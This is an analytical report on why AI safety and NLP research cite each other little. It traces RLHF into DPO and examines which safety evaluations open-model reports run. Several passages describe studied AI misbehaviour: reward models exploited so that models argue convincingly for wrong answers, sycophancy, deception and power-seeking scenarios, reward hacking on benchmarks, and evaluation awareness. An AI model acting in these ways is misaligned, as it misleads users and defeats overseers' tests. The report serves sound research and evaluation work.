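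Safety researchers have discussed this problem since at least 2022. The obvious remedy is to put the best posts on arXiv, but that can take a lot of work. One researcher logged 89 hours turning a blog post into a paper, including writing new material. arXiv also rejects some submissions. It rejected Nanda's post on how small networks suddenly learn to generalise, and then a version formatted like a paper. The research later appeared at ICLR.

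The difficulty only partly explains the missing citations, because researchers do cite posts when they want to. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2020 post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist that introduced the "logit lens", a way to see which word a model would predict at each stage of its computation. If NLP authors cite company blog posts but not safety forums, the format is probably not the reason.

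### Deliberate distance and attitudes to AI risk

Some researchers may know the other group's work and choose not to cite it. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some people in the alignment community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might help others build dangerous systems. One reader of *Alignment Gaps* suspected that much of the safety field deliberately isolates itself from academia, and that academics may distrust it in return.

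Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* gives an example of that distrust. Some researchers suspected that the questions in a large survey on AI risk were slanted because its organisers received money linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. Their distrust of the survey doesn't show that anyone left out a citation for the same reason.

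In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman tried to reduce both the fields' ignorance of each other and the distance between them. The paper noted that there had been "little interaction" between research on long-term AI risk and NLP, even though risk researchers were increasingly studying language models. Bowman argued that NLP researchers should engage with worries about long-term risk whether or not they were justified. If they were, the field should put more effort into interpretability, control and evaluation; if not, NLP researchers were well placed to correct a mistake that was attracting hundreds of millions of dollars and might lead to harmful regulation.

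Bowman made a more direct appeal in 2022, when announcing the Alignment Research Group at New York University. Bowman wrote that many open problems in alignment looked like NLP research, so NLP researchers were a natural fit. The announcement also addressed alignment's reputation, acknowledging some contact with effective altruists but denying that they had any special claim on these ideas. Bowman encouraged readers to take the basic argument seriously whatever they thought of the communities around it.

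A survey from the same year suggests that many NLP researchers were open to such arguments. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a group that included Bowman, collected responses from 480 people in May and June 2022. They analysed the 327 who had co-authored at least two ACL publications in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. These are the shares who agreed, leaving out people who took no side:

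| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| AI could plausibly transform society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% |

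The sample was far from representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while the Asia-Pacific region had 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Many respondents found the survey through Twitter. The last figure might have been higher with milder wording, as some people objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison. The results predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

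No one appears to have asked ACL authors the same questions in a later survey. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers in NLP and related fields for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). Only 29% considered current systems intelligent, and 16.2% saw building intelligent systems as a research goal. Researchers with the majority's views may find warnings about superhuman AI far-fetched, but the survey's main results don't measure concern about risk.

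Broader surveys seem to disagree, partly because their questions differ. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for predictions in October 2023, and roughly 40% reportedly gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most, and the answers suggested little concern about an existential threat, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Both results can be right, since someone can think a catastrophe is possible and still worry more about something else.

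*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the most useful survey for explaining missing citations. It tested whether 111 AI experts knew the basic terms of safety research. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% of the academics had at most heard of "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, and 70% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power.

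This suggests ignorance more than hostility. However, only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and most of those contacted were NeurIPS authors, not NLP researchers. Researchers may also know a problem without knowing the term for it. Someone who has never heard of "scalable oversight" may have spent years studying why annotators miss errors in long summaries.

### Telling the reasons apart

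A reference list can't show why a paper is missing from it, but some evidence favours one explanation over another:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | Readers from both groups see no bearing on the paper | The missing work tests the same method or offers a better baseline |
| Ignorance | The authors say they didn't know the work, or add it when a reviewer mentions it | One of them has cited it before |
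| Different vocabulary | A search for the authors' own keywords misses the work, but a description of the problem finds it | Both papers use the same terms |
| Hard-to-cite format | The authors cite arXiv versions of safety work but never forum posts | They cite other blog posts |
| Deliberate distance | The authors say so, or credit the idea to a later, more neutral source | They readily cite other safety-motivated work |

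A small study could start with pairs of papers, one from each group, that share many references although the later one doesn't cite the earlier one. Two readers, one from each group, would judge whether the earlier paper was relevant. If both thought so, the researchers would ask the later paper's authors whether they had known about it and why they hadn't cited it. Authors may be reluctant to admit that they left out a citation to keep their distance from the other group, so the study would probably underestimate how often this happens.

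The study also needs pairs in which both papers come from the same group, because with thousands of new papers a year, researchers overlook relevant work in their own field too. If NLP authors miss 60% of the relevant safety papers and 50% of the relevant NLP papers, most of the problem is the volume of the literature.

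## Tracing training methods from one side to the other

An ACL paper can describe a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), cite only the 2023 paper that introduced the method, and still depend on work that safety researchers did in 2017. A count of direct citations between the two groups would miss this dependence because the DPO paper belongs to neither, so training methods have to be traced separately.

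### How to trace a method

1. Find the first statement of the method. Follow the related-work sections backwards until the authors stop crediting somebody else with the idea.
2. Record the problem those authors wanted to solve, as they describe it in their introduction.
3. Follow the method's use. The methods sections of later papers are better evidence than their reference lists, because they show which algorithm, data and criteria the researchers took.
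4. Check whether the problem travelled with the method. Read the later introductions, then ask whether the experiments could have detected the original problem.

The experiments matter in the last step because a sentence about safety is easy to write. Finding the first statement of a method can also be surprisingly hard, as with RLHF.

### RLHF before chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) started from the problem that nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and that a simple formula may reward behaviour nobody wants. They linked this to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Bostrom, Russell and Amodei. They wrote that communicating people's real objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards addressing those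 concerns.

In the experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed better behaviour. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained to maximise the reward it predicted. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues cited about ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011, and acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues. Their contribution was to make that approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks. The year 2017 is still a sensible starting point here, because their paper combined the method with a worry about what AI systems might end up pursuing.

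Two years later, a team at OpenAI that included Christiano applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019). They thought that learning rewards for language was key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". They also wanted to help with ordinary NLP tasks that lacked training data or for which automatic scores were poor proxies for quality. Safety would therefore be "one of several aims" on the coding sheet described earlier.

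The standard RLHF method drew on NLP research as well as safety research. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier work that used human feedback to train translation and dialogue systems. They took the KL penalty, which keeps the new model close to the old one, from work by Jaques and colleagues on generating music and dialogue.

After Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 human comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The hired labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers warned that it was "perilous" to let the same pool of people train and judge a model, since the model could learn to exploit their habits. In 2024, Wen and colleagues produced a more worrying version of this failure when their models learned to argue convincingly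 for wrong answers.

### From dangerous systems to useful assistants

The next papers in the chain are about general-purpose assistants. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) warned on the first page of *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*'s introduction that problems with controlling AI "might produce truly devastating results" if future systems were more powerful and more widely used. They shared the concern that aligning extremely capable systems would be a different kind of problem, but thought the best preparation was to align current models.

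Askell and colleagues defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, or "HHH", a scheme meant to be simple and memorable. They called all three criteria at least somewhat subjective and noted that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures. They wrote that anyone who deploys an AI has to take responsibility for how alignment is defined.

Three months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It opened with a different problem, that larger language models don't automatically become better at doing what the user wants. They called the usual training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is different from following instructions helpfully and safely, and the term now referred to a problem that GPT-3 users had experienced themselves.

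Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". They also compared their method with the approach NLP researchers were taking at the time, which trained models on large collections of existing NLP tasks rewritten as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a baseline model 73% of the time, compared with 30% and 27% for GPT-3 models trained on two of these collections, FLAN and T0. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who most often wanted open-ended writing, so the test favoured InstructGPT, which was trained on such prompts.

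The InstructGPT paper's related-work section cites research that used human feedback as a reward for translation, dialogue, semantic parsing and story generation. This contradicts Gehrmann's remark that the paper cites no earlier work on training text generators with reinforcement learning, and it shows that the InstructGPT team knew at least part of the NLP literature.

A month later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a model to be helpful and harmless, two of Anthropic's three H's. They declined to define either word and mostly let crowdworkers interpret them. In one task, workers asked for help and chose the better of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which steered the conversations towards harm. Bai and colleagues warned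 that this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" spends much of its introduction arguing that alignment training doesn't make models less capable. It reports that the larger models improved on most standard NLP tests after RLHF, and it expects aligned models to be more user-friendly and easier to deploy. These benefits gave people a reason to adopt the method even if they had no interest in AI risk.

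### How DPO shortens the recipe

RLHF was still awkward to run because it needed a separate reward model and the language model had to keep generating new answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pursue the same objective without either.

Their derivation starts from the RLHF objective, which is to earn a high reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Researchers already knew what the best possible model looks like under this objective:

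π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives that answer. The starting, or reference, model is π_ref, the reward is r, and β (written λ in the earlier description of RLHF) sets the strength of the penalty. The best model shifts the starting model's probabilities towards answers with high rewards. Z(x) rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, calculating it would take far too much computation.

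Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model, which predicts which answer a person will prefer, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms are identical and cancel out. What remains is a loss that can be calculated directly from preference pairs:

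L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

- y_w is the answer the person preferred (the winner), and y_l is the one they rejected (the loser).
- The first fraction compares how likely the new model and the reference model are to give the preferred answer. The second does the same for the rejected answer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). It turns the difference into a predicted probability that a person prefers y_w.
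- E means the average over all the pairs. Because of the minus sign, the loss is small when the predicted probabilities are high.

At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the predicted probability is σ(0) = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely. The predicted probability then rises to about 0.59, and the loss falls to 0.53. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on the next update.

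DPO therefore removes the separate reward model, the reinforcement learning algorithm and the need to generate answers during training. It keeps the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry model and the penalty for drifting, which is built into the fractions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

DPO as first described also dropped the collection of new feedback during training, which earlier researchers had found useful. Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting feedback throughout training stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, labellers preferred the one trained with fresh feedback 71% of the time. DPO instead used a fixed set of pairs, and Rafailov and colleagues noted that in practice one would like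 to reuse public datasets. Repeating the process with new answers is possible but optional.

Reusing data makes preference training affordable for a small university group, which is probably a large part of DPO's appeal. But the new model then learns the standard of "better" used by annotators hired for another project.

### Whether the problem travelled

The introductions show the change in stated purpose fairly clearly:

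| Paper | Main problem in the introduction | Mention of wider AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Goals that are hard to write as a reward | Concerns about misaligned objectives |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Language tasks that only people can judge | Making reinforcement learning safe for real-world tasks |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Aligning general-purpose AI with human values | Possibly devastating results from future systems |
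| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Models that don't follow users' intentions | None beyond the harms of current models |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Training a helpful and harmless assistant | None beyond the harms of current models |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | RLHF is complicated and often unstable | One sentence on safe and controllable systems |

The change wasn't steady, since the strongest warning came in 2021. It also doesn't prove that anyone's motives changed. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, which was a project of OpenAI's alignment team. The introductions may differ because people write them for their readers, many of whom wanted a better chatbot by 2022.

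DPO is a clearer break from the five earlier papers. Its team was mostly at Stanford and included Christopher Manning, a prominent NLP researcher, and none of them had worked on those papers. DPO treats RLHF as an existing procedure with engineering problems, and its one sentence on safety cites the InstructGPT paper, not the older work on AI risk.

DPO's mathematics still addresses part of the original problem. It includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model because a learned reward is only reliable near the data it was learned from. Anyone who uses DPO takes this precaution, whether or not they know where it came from. But the penalty doesn't correct mistaken preferences, so if labellers consistently prefer a persuasive wrong answer, DPO will train the model to give it.

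If an NLP paper uses DPO and tests its model only by asking people which answers they prefer, the test would not detect that failure. Under the fourth step above, the paper has adopted the method without studying the problem. A paper that also checks the answers against facts the raters couldn't see still studies part of the problem, even if its introduction never mentions AI risk.

### What later papers took with them

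*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart and colleagues, shows how later work in the chain treated human values. It reviews 94 papers, chosen from 576, that each cite at least one of the four works by Christiano, Askell, Ouyang, Bai and their colleagues. The study therefore covers the RLHF part of the chain, but it didn't use the DPO paper as a starting point.

Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. These are the main results, with how often they agreed:

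| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Aims to maximise a single measure of utility | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Doesn't refer to a specific group whose values count | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

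The 79% is the most striking figure, but the readers' 75% agreement on it is only slightly better than chance. Two readers who each answered "no definition" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time. Presumably the readers differed over how much explanation counts as a description. The finding about preferences is more reliable, but the one about unchanging values is close to useless.

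Some of the other statistics are inconsistent. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they publish average about 70%. They also report that only 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of human raters, and that 77% of the papers with human raters didn't give it. Both can't be true, because if 29 papers were the remaining 23%, there would be about 126 papers with human raters, which is more than 94. Perhaps one of the figures counts the readers' answers instead of papers.

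The review describes Anthropic's HHH (helpful, honest, harmless) scheme as dominant in its sample. It names five papers that used Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data for training or testing, and five more that adopted HHH as a guiding principle. It gives no total, so it's unclear how common the reuse was. Still, these papers show that the criteria and the data can spread separately from the algorithm.

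Some of these results follow from how the team chose the papers. All four starting papers rely on comparisons between outputs, and three use the HHH criteria, so papers that cite them will tend to do the same. The team also ranked the papers by citations, which favours well-known work.

Smart and colleagues didn't separate papers by venue or motive. Their sample includes ordinary papers on preference training as well as work on supervising superhuman models, in which OpenAI researchers deliberately set aside "hard philosophical questions of human values". The 79% figure therefore doesn't show whether NLP researchers define values less often than safety researchers do. Somebody could find out by labelling the 94 papers by venue and motive, which would take a few days.

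Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers interpret the key words, so there was no precise definition of human values to lose when the methods moved into NLP. Ouyang and colleagues were cautious enough to specify whose preferences their model had learned. Most of the later papers don't, so that caution may have been lost.

### From open recipes back to safety research

Safety research also borrows methods and data from NLP research. Much of this borrowing comes through groups that publish complete training recipes, such as the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit with many NLP researchers. The following cases show how the borrowing works, but not how common it is.

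*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) combined methods from both sides. Companies use "character training" to give an assistant a particular personality and apparent values, but they hadn't published the full details, so the paper introduced an open version. Anthropic bases its own version on *Constitutional AI* (2022), an approach in which a model's own judgements, guided by written principles, replace human labels for harmlessness.

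Each of 11 personalities, such as loving, sarcastic or deliberately harmful, had a "constitution" of about ten statements. A large model read the constitution and answered prompts in character, while a smaller model answered the same prompts normally. DPO then trained the smaller model to prefer the in-character answers. Finally, the smaller model wrote about itself and talked to itself in character, and was then trained on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

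The preferred answer was always the one from the model that had been given the constitution, and no person compared the answers. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to learn from human preferences, but here it trains one model to copy another's behaviour. A study that counted every use of DPO as learning from people would misclassify this one.

The training worked well on small models. In one test, the original Llama model gave a normal first answer, and the trained model continued when the user asked for more. A classifier then predicted the intended personality from the second answer. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 after DPO alone and 0.95 after the full training. However, the method could produce the harmful assistant just as well, so a recognisable character does not show that a model has good values.

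Maiya and colleagues described open post-training as stuck in a "relatively outdated paradigm" of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One of them, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic, where these criteria originated. If they are right, the open community adopted criteria from AI companies, then fell behind when those companies moved on without publishing their methods. Secrecy would then explain more of the delay than either group ignoring the other's papers.

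Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) depended even more on open resources in *Alignment Pretraining*. They tested whether a language model behaves worse because its training text is full of stories and arguments about dangerous AI. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of its training text, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well.

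They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents covered situations similar to those scenarios, but the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of questions with no matching documents.

The drop is large, but random choices would have given 50%, so the ordinary model may have had no strong tendency either way. Tice and colleagues also acknowledge that single questions with two options are a simple test. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself would do during a long task.

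Tice and colleagues took their question from the AI safety community and many of their tools from open-source developers. In the acknowledgements, they wrote that the paper would not exist without essays by Alex Turner, nostalgebraist, Janus and Joe Carlsmith, writers associated with AI safety and its forums, or without the open-source work of groups including EleutherAI, Ai2 and Hugging Face.

For post-training, they used the instruction data published with Ai2's OLMo 3 model, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. This reduced misalignment in the ordinary model but slightly increased it in the model trained on the extra documents. They attribute the increase to a mismatch between the open safety data, which mostly teaches models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, and their own scenarios, which are about deception and seeking power. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't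 test it by training on better-matched data. They call for open datasets aimed at catastrophic misalignment. DPO needed no changes for the new purpose.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature and propose ways to train small open models against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and for all ten failures the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

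For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. Rafailov and colleagues developed DPO to simplify RLHF, and it has become the agents' default against one of the oldest worries in AI safety. The tests used text adventures and written scenarios, so they don't show that DPO solves the problem. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not extend to failures that people can't easily measure.

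The agents didn't necessarily choose DPO because it was the best option. Chen and colleagues found that the dominant literature led the agents to converge on one training method for each failure, though they switched methods for some failures when another worked better. In two extra experiments that required more novel ideas, scores on the target tests were at least as good as before. A separate behavioural check gave a much better result for power seeking but a worse one for sycophancy.

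If agents do more of this research, a method's popularity could become a stronger reason to keep using it, whichever group it came from. Tracing methods might also become easier, because few human authors document their sources as strictly as the agents had to. Before each training run, the agents had to write a short paper that explained the method and cited at least five earlier works, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did not match the explanation.

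## Checking which evaluations each side uses

A team that trains a model with DPO still has to choose tests to check whether the training worked. This choice is often better evidence of the team's concerns than the introduction to its paper, because running a test takes effort and the score may be embarrassing. Evaluation adoption means running a test that the other group made and reporting the result.

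### How to record it

The count starts with a list of tests, each labeled the same way as papers, by venue and by its makers' motive. XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, appeared at NAACL 2024, so it belongs to the NLP side by venue.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is harder to classify. Bowman is one of its authors, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes their hope that it would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". But recent reports on new models use it as a science test. If GPQA counts as a safety test, every developer that reports a GPQA score has adopted a safety evaluation. The adoption rate should therefore be calculated with and without such tests, as with InstructGPT in the citation count.

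For each test on the list, a coder then gives each paper one of three labels:

- **Run:** the authors report a score for a model that they trained or tested themselves.
- **Cited only:** the authors mention the test but report no score of their own.
- **Absent:** the test does not appear.

If the authors ran the test, the coder should also note whether the score is in the main results or an appendix, and whether it influenced the training. A good score means less on a test that developers used while adjusting the model than on one they held back. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a fully open multilingual model, makes this distinction unusually clearly. The developers used three tests, covering social bias, toxic language and dangerous knowledge, to guide alignment training, and held back all their other safety tests as a check.

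Suppose that 40 of 100 NLP-venue papers cite at least one test made by safety researchers, 10 run one, and 4 report the score in their main results. The adoption rate is 10%, or 4% if only main results count, whereas counting citations would give 40%. The 100 papers should include only those for which the tests make sense. For example, a test of whether a system will blackmail its operator can't be run on one that only translates sentences.

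The count should also cover system cards, the reports that AI laboratories publish with new models. System cards need their own label because a company may run the same test for both commercial and safety reasons.

### What two open reports tested

Two reports on fully open models illustrate the coding. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from Ai2, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

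| Kind of test | What it measures | Ettinger and colleagues | *K2-Horizon* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference win rate | How often a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's | Main results | Main results, for professional tasks |
| Instruction following | Whether answers obey instructions that software can check | Main results | Among the tests for small models |
| Refusal and jailbreaks | How often the model goes along with harmful requests | One average, outside the headline table | Separate chapter |
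| Truthfulness | Whether factual answers are right, or the model admits that it doesn't know | Main results, for factual recall | Main results |
| Sycophancy | Whether the model agrees with users who are wrong | Not in the main suite | Not in the main suite |
| Deception | Whether the model misleads people | Not in the main suite | Not in the main suite |
| Reward hacking | Whether the model passes a test without doing the task | Not in the main suite | Separate audit |
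| Evaluation awareness | Whether the model recognises a test and behaves differently | Not in the main suite | Not in the main suite |

The tests in the top half of the table roughly match the "helpful, honest and harmless" criteria. Those in the bottom half are closer to the safety community's distinctive concerns, and the two reports mostly leave them out of their main results.

About 4% of the prompts Ettinger and colleagues used for the 7B thinking model's instruction tuning were safety prompts. But their headline table, which compares the flagship model with nine others on 16 tests, includes no safety tests. A more detailed table adds a single safety score, which rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when they extended the 32B model's reinforcement learning. That was the second-largest gain in the table, yet they discuss the improvements in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following and then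 write that most other benchmarks were largely unchanged.

The single score combines several tests. *EvalCards* (2025) had already criticized this practice in the report on the previous model, OLMo 2, which gave one average for six safety datasets, so readers couldn't tell how the model did on toxicity, bias or hallucination. The *Olmo 3* appendix at least names six tests that the team used in development and four that it held out.

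*K2-Horizon* checked for reward hacking by examining successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to verify that the model had really solved the tasks. Safety researchers look for the same behaviour, but developers also have a more ordinary reason to do so, because cheating makes benchmark scores meaningless.

### Tests on the safety and NLP sides

Recent safety-motivated papers concentrate on the bottom half of the table. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers and Tice and colleagues' scenarios both dealt with deception. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for evaluation awareness, which is relevant to Bowman's point about systems that only look harmless during testing.

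The NLP side is harder to describe because nobody appears to have counted how many NLP-venue papers test for sycophancy, deception or evaluation awareness. The safety papers in Dönmez and Falenska's corpus mostly rely on collections of harmful prompts. The 497 alignment papers that Dönmez and Falenska identified would be a good starting point for a count.

A low count could mean that there are few good tests to adopt, rather than that NLP researchers are ignoring them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested known risks with predefined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 dealt with risks that are anticipated but not yet fully understood, and only two could reveal failures that nobody had foreseen.

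Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates. These rates ignore how serious a failure is and how often the situation arises. To correct for frequency, they multiply the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. By their formula, it would fail to refuse about 11 self-harm requests and 1,500 violence requests in every million messages. (Their own table has a much larger figure for violence, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

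### Counting influence instead of use

No central record shows which papers run which benchmarks, as Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, point out. Their study of adoption therefore measures influence instead. They found 31 papers, published between November 2022 and November 2024, that introduced a benchmark for one of three risks:

- jailbreaks (12 papers);
- hallucination, or made-up facts (13);
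- prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model (6).

For comparison, they collected 382 papers on the same risks that did not introduce a benchmark, using four curated reading lists on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared the groups on citations and GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark), both in total and per day, and on the number of scientific fields citing each paper.

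The benchmark papers had significantly more stars, but not significantly more citations. The difference in total stars corresponds to a Cliff's delta of 0.35, which means that a randomly chosen benchmark would have more stars than a randomly chosen comparison paper about 67% of the time, ignoring ties. For citations per day, the figure is 56%.

Chu and colleagues also found that benchmarks with a prominent author had more citations. The correlation between citations per day and the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors was 0.71. The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Benchmarks with working code also had more citations than those without accessible code, but tidier code made no clear difference.

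Two researchers then tried to run the benchmarks' code, spending up to four hours on each. They got 68% of the benchmarks to run, but only 39% without changes. The paper's discussion puts the share that needed changes at 61%, but that figure includes benchmarks with no code or code that never worked. The results imply that about 29% ran only after changes.

Even 29% is enough to complicate a study of adoption. If two teams repair the same benchmark differently, they will report scores under the same name for different tests. Coders should note the benchmark's version and any changes.

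The study can't show whether NLP and safety researchers use each other's tests, because it didn't separate the two groups, and the three risks it covers don't include deception or sycophancy. Citations are also a poor measure of use, since Liu and colleagues found that most citations in recent NLP papers are passing mentions.

### Safety tests that track capability

A safety test is less useful if models score better on it simply by becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, studied this problem in 2024. They called it "safetywashing" when somebody presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. Their method had three steps:

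1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, then compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation.

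When there are no ties, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. The result is 1 if both rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. These are some of their results:

| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
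|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting requests for harmful content | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
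| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. By that standard, the preference tests popular in post-training measured much the same thing as a mathematics exam, and so did GPQA, which the safety community had adopted for oversight experiments. The more capable models were also more sycophantic. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the Alignment Forum post that presented the work. Ren and colleagues also published the work at NeurIPS, so readers in both communities could easily find it.

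A low correlation doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. WMDP's correlation is negative almost by design, because more knowledge means a lower safety score. The correlations are also calculated across different models, so they don't show what happens when developers train a single model to do better on a test. When Wen and colleagues trained a model with RLHF, for example, people's approval of its answers rose far more than the answers' correctness.

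Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. Their data show that many tests were poor but don't support a claim that broad, because a worry can be justified before anyone has a good test for it.

### What later tests added

The models in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now old. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. Two of them, R-Judge and InjecAgent, were published at NLP venues.

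R-Judge tests how well a model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its correlation with capability depends on the scoring method. The correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.76 for R-Judge's official score, F1, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model classified correctly.

F1 also has an odd weakness:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

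Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe. In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.69. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues scored, although the program can't distinguish a safe record from an unsafe one.

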